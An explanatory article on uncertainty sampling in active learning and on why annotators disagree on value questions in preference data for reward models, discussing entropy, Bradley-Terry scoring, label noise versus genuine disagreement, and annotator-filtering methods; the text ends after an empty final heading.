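# Uncertainty sampling and annotator disagreement on value questions

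## How a model chooses what people label

Uncertainty sampling is a method for choosing which examples people should label when there is time or money to label only some of them. A model makes a prediction for every unlabeled example, and people label the examples whose predictions are least certain. The method dates from the 1990s and belongs to active learning, the part of machine learning in which a model's current predictions guide which training data is collected next.

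Uncertainty sampling suits tasks in which each example has a right answer that a competent person can supply. Many of the labels developers now collect instead record judgments, such as whether a joke is offensive or which of two pieces of advice is better. On these questions, a prediction near 50% may reflect real disagreement among people, and the label may then depend on who answers.

### Labels and reward models

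An item is one thing to label, such as a comment to rate or a prompt with two answers to compare. The people who label items are annotators. Together they form the annotator pool, whose composition is the share of annotators from each group. An item is a value question when its label depends on a judgment of what is good, harmful, offensive or acceptable.

Labeling can be very slow. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) gives the example of speech recordings, where marking every phoneme (a basic unit of sound) can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

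A central use of value labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models to give answers that people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Engineers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. The reward model then scores answers in place of the annotators while the language model trains.

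A comparison contains no numbers, so something has to connect "A is better than B" to a score for each answer. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to every score would therefore change none of these chances. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

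### The active learning loop

Lewis and Gale (1994) named uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, they wanted to train a program to sort news stories by topic. Choosing stories at random for people to label worked badly for rare topics. If one story in a thousand belongs to a topic and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain no story on that topic. Lewis and Gale instead proposed choosing the stories in a loop.

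1. Train a first model on a handful of labeled items.
2. Use the model to score every unlabeled item for uncertainty.
3. Select the few items with the highest scores.
4. Have an annotator label them.
5. Retrain the model on all the labels collected so far, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function is the rule that scores the items and selects which ones people label. Uncertainty sampling is one of many acquisition functions.

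Lewis and Gale tried the loop on the titles of Associated Press stories, using ten topics and a pool of 319,463 titles. Each run began with three titles on the topic. In every round the program picked four more, two with predictions just above 0.5 and two just below, and after 249 rounds it had 999 labeled titles. For most topics, random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it needed 500 times as many. For six of the ten topics, the 999 selected titles produced a better classifier than the full set did. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their training method handled large data sets poorly, so the comparison with random sampling probably overstates the loop's advantage somewhat.

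Other tests show smaller gains from uncertainty sampling. Settles trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 new labels, accuracy was 0.81 with uncertainty sampling and 0.73 with random sampling.

The 1994 experiment used no annotators, which matters a good deal for value questions. The program looked up each label in a keyword field that the stories already had. The labels were messy (the topic "bonds" included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond), but each title had exactly one, and it would have been the same whoever looked it up.

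Developers have since applied active learning to material that people do disagree about. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built a content filter, compares the company's active learning strategy with random sampling. About 40 percent of the actively selected samples received at least one "undesired" label, against 3.4 percent of the random ones. Hateful content made up 3.09 percent of the actively selected samples and 0.17 percent of the random ones. The choice of acquisition function can thus change how often annotators see a given kind of content by a factor of ten or more.

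### Scoring items by entropy

The most common measure of uncertainty is entropy, a number for how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes/no label to which the model gives probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With two possible labels, entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. Ranking items by entropy then gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to 0.5, the rule Lewis and Gale used. Unlike that rule, entropy also works with three or more labels.

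Suppose a model must predict whether a moderator should remove each of three comments. The comments and probabilities are invented, and the last column is for the argument that follows.

| Item | Predicted chance of "remove" | Entropy (bits) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement for fake watches, posted forty times | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.0475 |
| An insult, or perhaps a greeting, in a regional slang | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
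| A joke about a religious custom | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Annotators label the joke first. Of the three, it is also the only value question where moderators could understand every word and still disagree.

The entropy score doesn't show why the prediction is 0.52. The training data may have included few jokes of this kind, in which case more labels would move the prediction. It may instead have included many that annotators disagreed about, in which case another thousand labels might leave the prediction about the same. Uncertainty that more labels could remove is called epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain is called aleatoric. The entropy of a single prediction adds the two together.

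### Why near-even items look most informative

The preference for near-even items has a mathematical basis. Let s be the model's score for "yes", with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Statisticians measure how much one label reveals about s by its Fisher information. This is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, or how sharply the fit worsens as s moves away from its best value. If y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the log-likelihood of one label is ys − log(1 + exp(s)). Differentiating twice and changing the sign gives p(1 − p) for either answer.

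That quantity is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so it takes a little more than five labels on items like the watch advertisement to supply as much information as one label on an evenly balanced item. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derive the same result and advise readers to "measure where uncertainty is highest."

For pairs of answers, Liu and colleagues show that a second factor multiplies the same factor p(1 − p), and that it grows with the difference between the two answers in the features the model uses. Two near-copies of the same answer have a p of about 0.5, but the model learns almost nothing from comparing them. A good query is therefore a balanced comparison between answers that really differ, and many arguments about values fit that description.

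For a yes/no label, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the answers. If the model's p is correct, the most informative item is by definition the one on which annotators would split most evenly. A label on such an item helps estimate the share of annotators who would say "yes". The calculation does not determine whether that share is worth estimating, or for which population.

Researchers still build on this reasoning. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that pairs with a small difference in reward are the most ambiguous and so the most informative to ask about. In their example, the estimated reward gap for one pair is very imprecise, but all plausible values are above zero. For a second pair, the range of plausible values is narrow and includes zero. Some established designs would label the first pair next because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun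 would label the second because it is the only pair for which it's still unclear which answer people prefer.

*CoAct* (2026) presents a method for collecting preference labels and compares it with earlier uncertainty rules. One rule picks the prompts with the highest predictive entropy in the language model's own output, and another picks the pairs with the least certain Bradley-Terry prediction. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the least certain pairs to a powerful language model instead of an annotator.

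In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) propose two rules that favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality rather than near-ties, which they argue give a good signal for training. Their system matched or beat fixed data sets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Any worry about sending contested items to annotators applies much less to rules like these than to rules that seek out near-ties.

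### What the loop takes for granted

In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions behind the standard loop: each item has a single true label, the annotator (often called the "oracle") supplies that label without error, and every item costs the same to label. They regard the last as less critical. The Associated Press experiment met the first two by construction, since a fixed keyword counted as the truth.

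Reward models allow for some disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two annotators may answer differently, and the same annotator may answer differently on two days. But the formula has no term for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, it treats everyone as having the same underlying preferences, so disagreement counts as random variation around one shared score. Zhao and Jun also assume, for their proofs, that the true gap is never exactly zero, which means that every pair has a winner and the purpose of labeling is to find it.

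These assumptions are reasonable for baseball and hockey. For value questions, whether they are appropriate depends on why the labels differ, and the loop does not distinguish between the several possible explanations.

### Noise, ambiguity and contested items

Noise is variation from slips, inattention or misunderstanding that the annotator would correct on reflection. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) documents some examples. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. A month or more later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. One item paired a statement that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people with a claim that their presence helped to convert people. One annotator had marked the claim as following from the statement, with an explanation about a speaker who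 "does not understand", which fits neither sentence. In the second round, all four annotators, including that one, rejected the label.

Such retractions were a minority, as annotators confirmed 88.57 percent of their own label-and-explanation pairs, even though Weber-Genzel and colleagues had drawn the items from a collection that includes only sentences with conflicting labels. Most of the variation in those labels remained after annotators reviewed their own work.

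Ambiguity is variation that arises because the item or the instruction allows more than one reading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to database software. One answer described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other printed the command line a user would see. An annotator who expected a character sketch and one who expected a simulation will choose differently. Neither has made a mistake, and a clearer prompt would resolve their disagreement.

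A contested item is one on which careful annotators who understand the task still give different labels. One example, also from Zhang and colleagues, is the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer stated that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed ways to do it. Rereading or rewording the item does not help, because the annotators disagree about how people may treat animals. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise that hides an item's true label from disagreement that arises when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience.

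The natural record for a contested item is a label distribution, the share of a population that would give each possible label, but the standard loop often records only one person's answer. The categories of disagreement also overlap in practice, since a tired annotator can misread an ambiguous comment about a divisive subject.

### The claim in three links

Uncertainty sampling on value questions could make the finished model depend more on who labeled the data. This would happen only if three things are true.

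1. Model uncertainty tracks human disagreement. The items with the highest uncertainty scores must contain more contested items than a random sample would. This fails if the scores mostly reflect thin data, or if models give confident predictions on questions that divide people.
2. Disagreement follows group lines. If people differ on contested items for reasons unrelated to age, politics, religion or nationality, then changing the mix of groups in the pool will change little. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, find group effects mainly in socially charged tasks such as judging toxic language, and warn against predicting a person's answer from group membership.
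3. Selection therefore raises the weight of pool composition. Where 95 percent of people in every group would remove a comment, replacing some annotators with others leaves the usual label as it was. Where 52 percent would remove it and the groups differ, a modest change in the pool can reverse the majority, and uncertainty sampling spends the labeling budget on items of this second sort.

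## Why annotators disagree: error, ambiguity, taste and values

All three links depend on why people's labels differ. Replacing some annotators with others could change a lot if most disagreement came from convictions, but would change little if it came from careless mistakes, since everyone makes them.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from one to five, and the difference between an annotator's two scores shows which answer they preferred. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with language models.

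A pair counts as diverging if annotators picked different winners, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. About 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverge. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on that release learned nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then separately coded another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their codes agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

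| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

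Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Some people want a list of considerations and others want a short reply, a difference in taste that may involve no moral disagreement. Pairs like this still count as contested items.

Only three of the ten causes plausibly involve values: safety, whether to comply, and how to refuse. Together they account for at most 4 percent of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 and between 20 and 41 percent in MultiPref, depending on how often the three occur together. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the difference. So a good deal of genuine disagreement in preference data is about style, and an acquisition function that favored split votes would select many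 pairs where annotators disagree about length.

The sharpest disagreements may have a different mix of causes. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict how much annotators' scores for an answer would vary, and used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Among the 50 prompts whose answers it predicted would be most divisive, 42 percent involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 16 percent involved an underspecified task.

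Researchers assigned the causes in the table by reading the pairs, and annotators might have given other reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) studied a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It compared the causes linguists had assigned to disagreements with causes researchers later assigned from explanations that annotators wrote while labeling. The two sets matched poorly, with an alpha of 0.30. In about 13 percent of cases, annotators had given the same label for different reasons.

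The other limit is that the row for errors covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators missed or thought unimportant, but not the annotators' own slips. A misclick doesn't show in the text of a pair, and a researcher looking for a cause of the disagreement will usually find one, because two answers nearly always differ in length or format. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements. That may be right, but coding the pairs could not have revealed how many labels were careless.

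### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle these pairs. They trained two Bradley-Terry models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. One was trained on the majority label for each pair and the other on every annotator's label. For 500 new MultiPref pairs, they recorded the probability each model gave to its preferred answer.

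| How annotators had judged the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Picked different winners | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Strongly preferred different winners | 0.82 | 0.69 |

A well-calibrated model would give probabilities near 0.5 for pairs that split annotators evenly. These models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more confident where the division was strongest. Majority labels contribute to the problem because they record a three-to-one vote as a win, the same as a four-to-none vote. Training on every label made the models less confident overall, but it did not separate divided pairs from agreed ones. The results were a little better for HelpSteer2, where the model trained on majority labels gave an average of 0.72 on divided pairs and 0.75 on agreed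 ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked pairs by how close the prediction was to 0.5, as uncertainty sampling does, and checked whether strongly divided pairs ranked highest. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks above a randomly chosen agreed one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2. At least with these models, sending annotators the least certain pairs would not have given them more of the divided ones than choosing pairs at random. Models that predicted a spread of rewards for each answer did better, scoring up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

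Using a language model as the judge did not help. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74 percent of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73 percent of the pairs they agreed on.

### Asking the same person again

Researchers often use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that is not error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced it to cover genuine disagreement, subjectivity and cases where several answers are plausible. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, contrast it with error, where a label has an invalid cause such as a misread instruction or a faulty interface. However, researchers cannot tell from a single round of labels whether an annotator made a mistake or holds a different view.

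The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask the same person again. Suppose each person has a settled answer to a yes/no question and gives the opposite answer by accident with probability e. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability

d = 2e(1 − e)

If everyone had the same settled answer, two different people would also disagree at rate d. Now suppose that a share q of all pairs of people have different settled answers. The rate of disagreement between people becomes

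D = d + q(1 − 2d), which gives q = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

If annotators slip 10 percent of the time, two labels from the same person on the same item differ 18 percent of the time, so d is 0.18. If two people disagree on 40 percent of items, q is about 0.34, which means that about a third of pairs hold different views on a typical item. Without the repeat labels, we couldn't tell how much of the 40 percent came from different views and how much from slips.

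Some repeat tests point to real disagreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reversed order after a substantial delay. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.69 when they judged form and 0.45 when they judged meaning. These figures are on different scales, so they don't yield a value for q, but if the disagreement were real, we would expect annotators to be consistent with themselves and differ from one another.

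*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found a similar pattern without repeating items. Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83 percent of responses. Much of the variation was therefore between people with clear views.

People waver more on moral questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and features reshuffled so that participants would not recognize them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design with fewer than 50 participants,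 repeating three scenarios chosen to divide people and three chosen to produce agreement.

On average, participants in the larger study gave something other than their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. At 20 percent, the formula for d implies that two answers from the same person could differ up to 32 percent of the time. A researcher who ignored this would mistake a good deal of individual inconsistency for disagreement between people.

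Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as the years of life a transplant would add, dependents and past crimes, and used those weights to score both patients. Participants wavered most when their own scores for the two patients were close. Uncertainty sampling selects items with near-even predictions, which can occur because people firmly disagree with one another or because each person finds the choice hard. The selected items may well include plenty of both kinds.

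Repeat labeling can mistake a change of mind for noise. Some of the kidney participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others changed their answers with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should respect the first kind of change if it comes from reflection and ignore changes caused by fatigue. The formula above includes both in e.

A person can also misread an instruction the same way twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so repeat labels would make their disagreement look like one about values, when a clearer instruction might remove it.

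The choice of items to repeat can also mislead. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Annotators' first scores on these texts had been weakly correlated. The two annotators' new scores had a correlation of 0.68, higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier scores. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way, but the researchers had also deliberately included texts with large initial differences. Some of those differences would have been accidental, and accidental differences tend to shrink on a second measurement even if nobody has learned anything.

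Ghafouri and colleagues tried a variant that changes the wording but keeps the request the same. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5 percent for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24 percent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

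The average rating for the reactor question was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other. Random wavering would have canceled out across annotators, as it did for the Goldman Sachs questions. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as annotators being swayed by alarming words, but the annotators may have seen a difference in danger that the researchers did not.

### A second round with explanations

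Weber-Genzel and colleagues first collected 1,933 explanations for labels on 500 items, then had the same annotators judge the explanations. They counted a label on an item as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation for it.

The items started with 878 different labels. By this definition, 129 were errors. The other 749, an average of 1.5 per item, were labels that someone was prepared to defend. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the errors were removed.

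Whether a label counts as an error or a valid minority reading depends on who judges it. One item paired a statement that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the claim as contradicting the statement. That annotator later rejected their explanation for the label, which would make it an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, which would make the label a valid minority reading.

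More often, the other annotators were stricter about an explanation than the annotator who wrote it. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels with an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 642 labels remained and agreement rose to 0.69. Deleting whatever most people reject tends to raise agreement whether or not the deleted labels were mistakes, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the data is cleaner. The label "neutral" marks a claim that the text neither supports nor contradicts, and for 60 percent of its rejected explanations, only the other annotators had rejected the explanation, while the annotator who wrote it still accepted it.

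This risk is probably greater for value questions. Annotators deciding whether one sentence follows from another can point to words in the text. But if the question is how people may discipline a pet, an annotator who finds a view wrong may also feel that the explanation for it makes no sense.

Letting annotators judge their own explanations protects minority views better, though imperfectly. In the second round, annotators saw everyone's reasons, so a retraction could mean they had noticed a slip or that the others had persuaded them. A confident annotator can also defend a misreading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item separately from each annotator's stable tendencies. The model could help find an annotator who misreads a whole category of items in the same way.

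### Filtering out raters

Both methods require extra labels. Judging annotators by how often they agree with others requires fewer. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), a paper on emotion labels, describes this as the dominant way to assess annotator quality. It also notes that some researchers delete annotations with low agreement.

In a hypothetical case, 70 of 100 annotators always allow a certain kind of joke, the other 30 always remove it, and none makes a mistake. Each person in the majority agrees with about 70 percent of the others, and each person in the minority with about 30 percent. A rule that drops annotators who agree with less than half of the others therefore excludes the entire minority. The remaining labels are unanimous, so these jokes look easy to label, and nothing in the cleaned data shows that anyone objected.

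Testing annotators for self-consistency helps only partly. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents software that scores annotators on a combination of their agreement with themselves and with others. If the two parts have equal weight, a dissenter who agrees with themselves 95 percent of the time and with others 30 percent of the time would average 62.5 percent. A careless annotator with 70 and 65 percent would rank higher, at 67.5 percent. Users can set the weight so that only self-agreement counts, which would put the dissenter first.

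Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data can be used to check how often an unpopular label is a mistake. For an earlier project, 100 crowdworkers had labeled the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their own annotators' 878 labels by how few crowdworkers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, as later judged by the annotators who had assigned them. Someone still defended the other 65, and at least 54 of those were on items with more than one defensible label. Unpopularity is some evidence of error, since only about 15 percent of all the labels were errors, but deleting the 100 least popular labels would have removed nearly two valid labels for each mistake.

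Annotators' explanations for their labels were more useful for finding errors than the labels' popularity. Ranking labels by other annotators' verdicts on the explanations put 47 errors in the top 100. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, found 46 when it could read the explanations.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering annotators by consistency instead of agreement, which sounds safer for minorities. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6 percent of prompts. If so, much of what developers take for human values could be noise.

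The analysis behind this figure did not use repeat labels, however. The researchers had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

An annotator with a low ratio rates prompts on the same theme similarly, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of stable preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be applying a careful standard, while another who rates them all between 90 and 100 may simply object to the topic. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the first annotator gets the higher inconsistency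 score.

Ghafouri and colleagues' test of related prompts includes one about how a school records and shares grades and another about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Annotators count as consistent on this test if they rate the second prompt more than 15 points higher. But the same gap raises the inconsistency ratio if both prompts fall under one theme.

In the simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues split annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing either half therefore changes a fair number of labels, and the paper does not explain how the two counts lead to 18.6 percent. Its other headline figure, a shift of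 13 points in average ratings, is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The less consistent half was also more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the data toward permissiveness. Their numbers would fit equally well if people who judge each prompt separately find fewer of them harmful than people who condemn a whole topic. If so, the filter removes a point of view. Age, politics, religion and other background traits explained very little of the ratio, so a developer who checked the demographic balance of the pool before and after filtering would probably not notice the loss. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

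### When a task counts as subjective

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by deciding in advance that a task is subjective. Xu and colleagues write that preference judgments are "inherently subjective", and that differences in how annotators weigh accuracy, brevity or empathy are therefore not errors. They want developers to preserve these differences for their own sake.

The usual evidence that a task is subjective is that people disagree about it. It is then circular to conclude that the disagreement is genuine because the task is subjective, and anyone who reasons this way can't discover that a particular disagreement was a slip. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that separating error from genuine disagreement remains a practical challenge. They also cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but that estimate comes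 from the coding scheme that had no category for annotators' slips.

The same circular reasoning can also work in the opposite direction. If researchers assume a task is objective, every minority label looks like a mistake. They long assumed this about natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* included 12 items on which all the original annotators had agreed, and new annotators disagreed about those too.

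Ghafouri and colleagues studied repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical answer at least 15 points differently. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases by cause, but they assigned different causes to two cases with the same pair of scores. They classed a drop from 100 to 50 for a polite reply to a thank-you as a "non-attitude", meaning that the person had no real preference. They classed the same pair of scores for a reply to a request for a short story as a "constructed preference", meaning one the person had formed on the spot.

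The scores were the same, so the researchers' view of the topic decided the category. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the four value-laden cases. They acknowledge that the topic informed their coding, so the pattern is weak evidence about what annotators had in mind.

One solution is to get the evidence from annotators, by having them answer again later or judge their own reasons, and to apply the same test to every task, whatever its reputation. The researcher still has to make some choices, because whether an answer is a mistake depends partly on whether the instructions ask people to apply a rule or give their own opinion. But a repeat test can at least provide evidence for or against error, on a question about hate speech as well as on one about baseball.

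Checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Yet *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported this kind of agreement.

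## How closely model uncertainty follows human disagreement

Model uncertainty did not follow human disagreement in the reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. There is still a good mathematical reason to expect it to, and in some settings it does.

### Why the link should hold

Developers usually train classifiers and reward models by minimizing log loss. If the model gives probability q to the label an annotator chose, the loss for that label is −ln q, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss.

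Suppose ten annotators judge a joke, six choose "remove" and four choose "keep", and the training data includes all ten labels. If the model's probability of "remove" is q, its average loss on the joke is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope is zero when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6 and a loss of 0.673. A model that predicted 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.984, because each of the four "keep" labels would have a loss of 2.30.

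The minimum loss of 0.673 is also the entropy of a 6-to-4 split in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (0.97 bits). If all ten annotators agree, the loss is lowest when the model is certain, which means its entropy is zero. A model that reached the minimum on every item would therefore be more uncertain the more evenly annotators had split, and uncertainty sampling would pick the most contested items first.

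Most training sets have only one label per item, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. If the model sees a thousand similar jokes with one label each, and 600 of the labels are "remove", its loss is again lowest when it gives "remove" a probability of about 0.6. But it would make the same prediction if everyone agreed on which 600 jokes to remove and the model couldn't tell them from the other 400. Single labels therefore don't show whether the model's uncertainty comes from disagreement between people or from differences between jokes that it has not learned to recognize.

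### How it can fail

Many developers train on the majority label instead. The joke then has the single label "remove", its loss is −ln q, and training pushes q toward 1. The entropy falls toward zero, although four of the ten annotators disagreed.

Small panels preserve some disagreement by accident. If 60 percent of a population would remove each of many similar jokes, a majority of a random panel of five will vote to remove a given joke 68 percent of the time, so a model trained on many such panels' majority votes would predict about 0.68. With panels of 51, the figure is about 93 percent. Larger panels identify the majority view more reliably but preserve less evidence of disagreement.

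Lack of data is a separate problem, worst at the start of the loop. With five labels on a certain kind of joke, the estimated share of "remove" labels has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 500 labels, the error falls to about 2. High entropy in early rounds therefore mostly marks unfamiliar items. In later rounds, this part of the uncertainty shrinks while the disagreement remains, so model uncertainty should follow disagreement more closely.

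Good calibration doesn't show that a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement. A calibrated model is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item on which annotators split 60 to 40. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that predicts it with 100 percent confidence has no calibration error, yet its prediction carries no information about the 40 percent who disagreed.

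### News articles and images

In *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, Brew, Greene and Cunningham (2010) compared model uncertainty with human disagreement on economic news articles. Non-experts had marked the articles as relevant or irrelevant and as positive or negative in tone. Brew and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on these labels, then calculated the rank correlation between each classifier's uncertainty about the articles and how much people had disagreed about them. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the articles in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

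The correlations were 0.60 and 0.57 for relevance, and both were 0.32 for tone. To see how consistent the human judgments were, Brew and colleagues took articles with more than ten labels, repeatedly divided the labels into two random groups, and ranked the articles by consensus in each group. The two rankings correlated at 0.74 for relevance and 0.82 for tone. People's consensus on tone was fairly stable, but the classifiers' uncertainty followed it poorly. Brew and colleagues attribute this partly to the classifiers' reliance on word counts, which did not separate positive articles from negative ones very well.

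They also changed the order in which the tone classifier received its training articles. Putting the articles it was least certain about first made it learn faster, except at the very beginning, while putting those with the least human consensus first made it learn more slowly. The articles the classifier was least certain about therefore could not have been the same ones people disagreed about most.

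Brew and colleagues concluded that disagreement "is an indicator of poor training data", but that conclusion depends on their having scored the classifier by accuracy. Accuracy requires one correct label per article, so a classifier gets no credit for learning that readers disagree about an article.

Modern image models show a similar range. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight of them on two datasets. In one, up to ten people had judged the emotion on each face. In the other, about 51 people had named the animal or vehicle in each small, blurry photograph. The rank correlation between a model's entropy and human disagreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 for faces and from 0.24 to 0.35 for objects. Among the images that people had disagreed on, all eight models gave the same answer for 46 percent of the faces and 78 percent of the objects.

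Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the source of the labels may matter, since the face models learned from majority votes and the object models from one label per image. The comparison doesn't show whether it does, because people also disagreed far more about faces, and large differences in disagreement are easier to rank than small ones.

### Items that only the model finds hard

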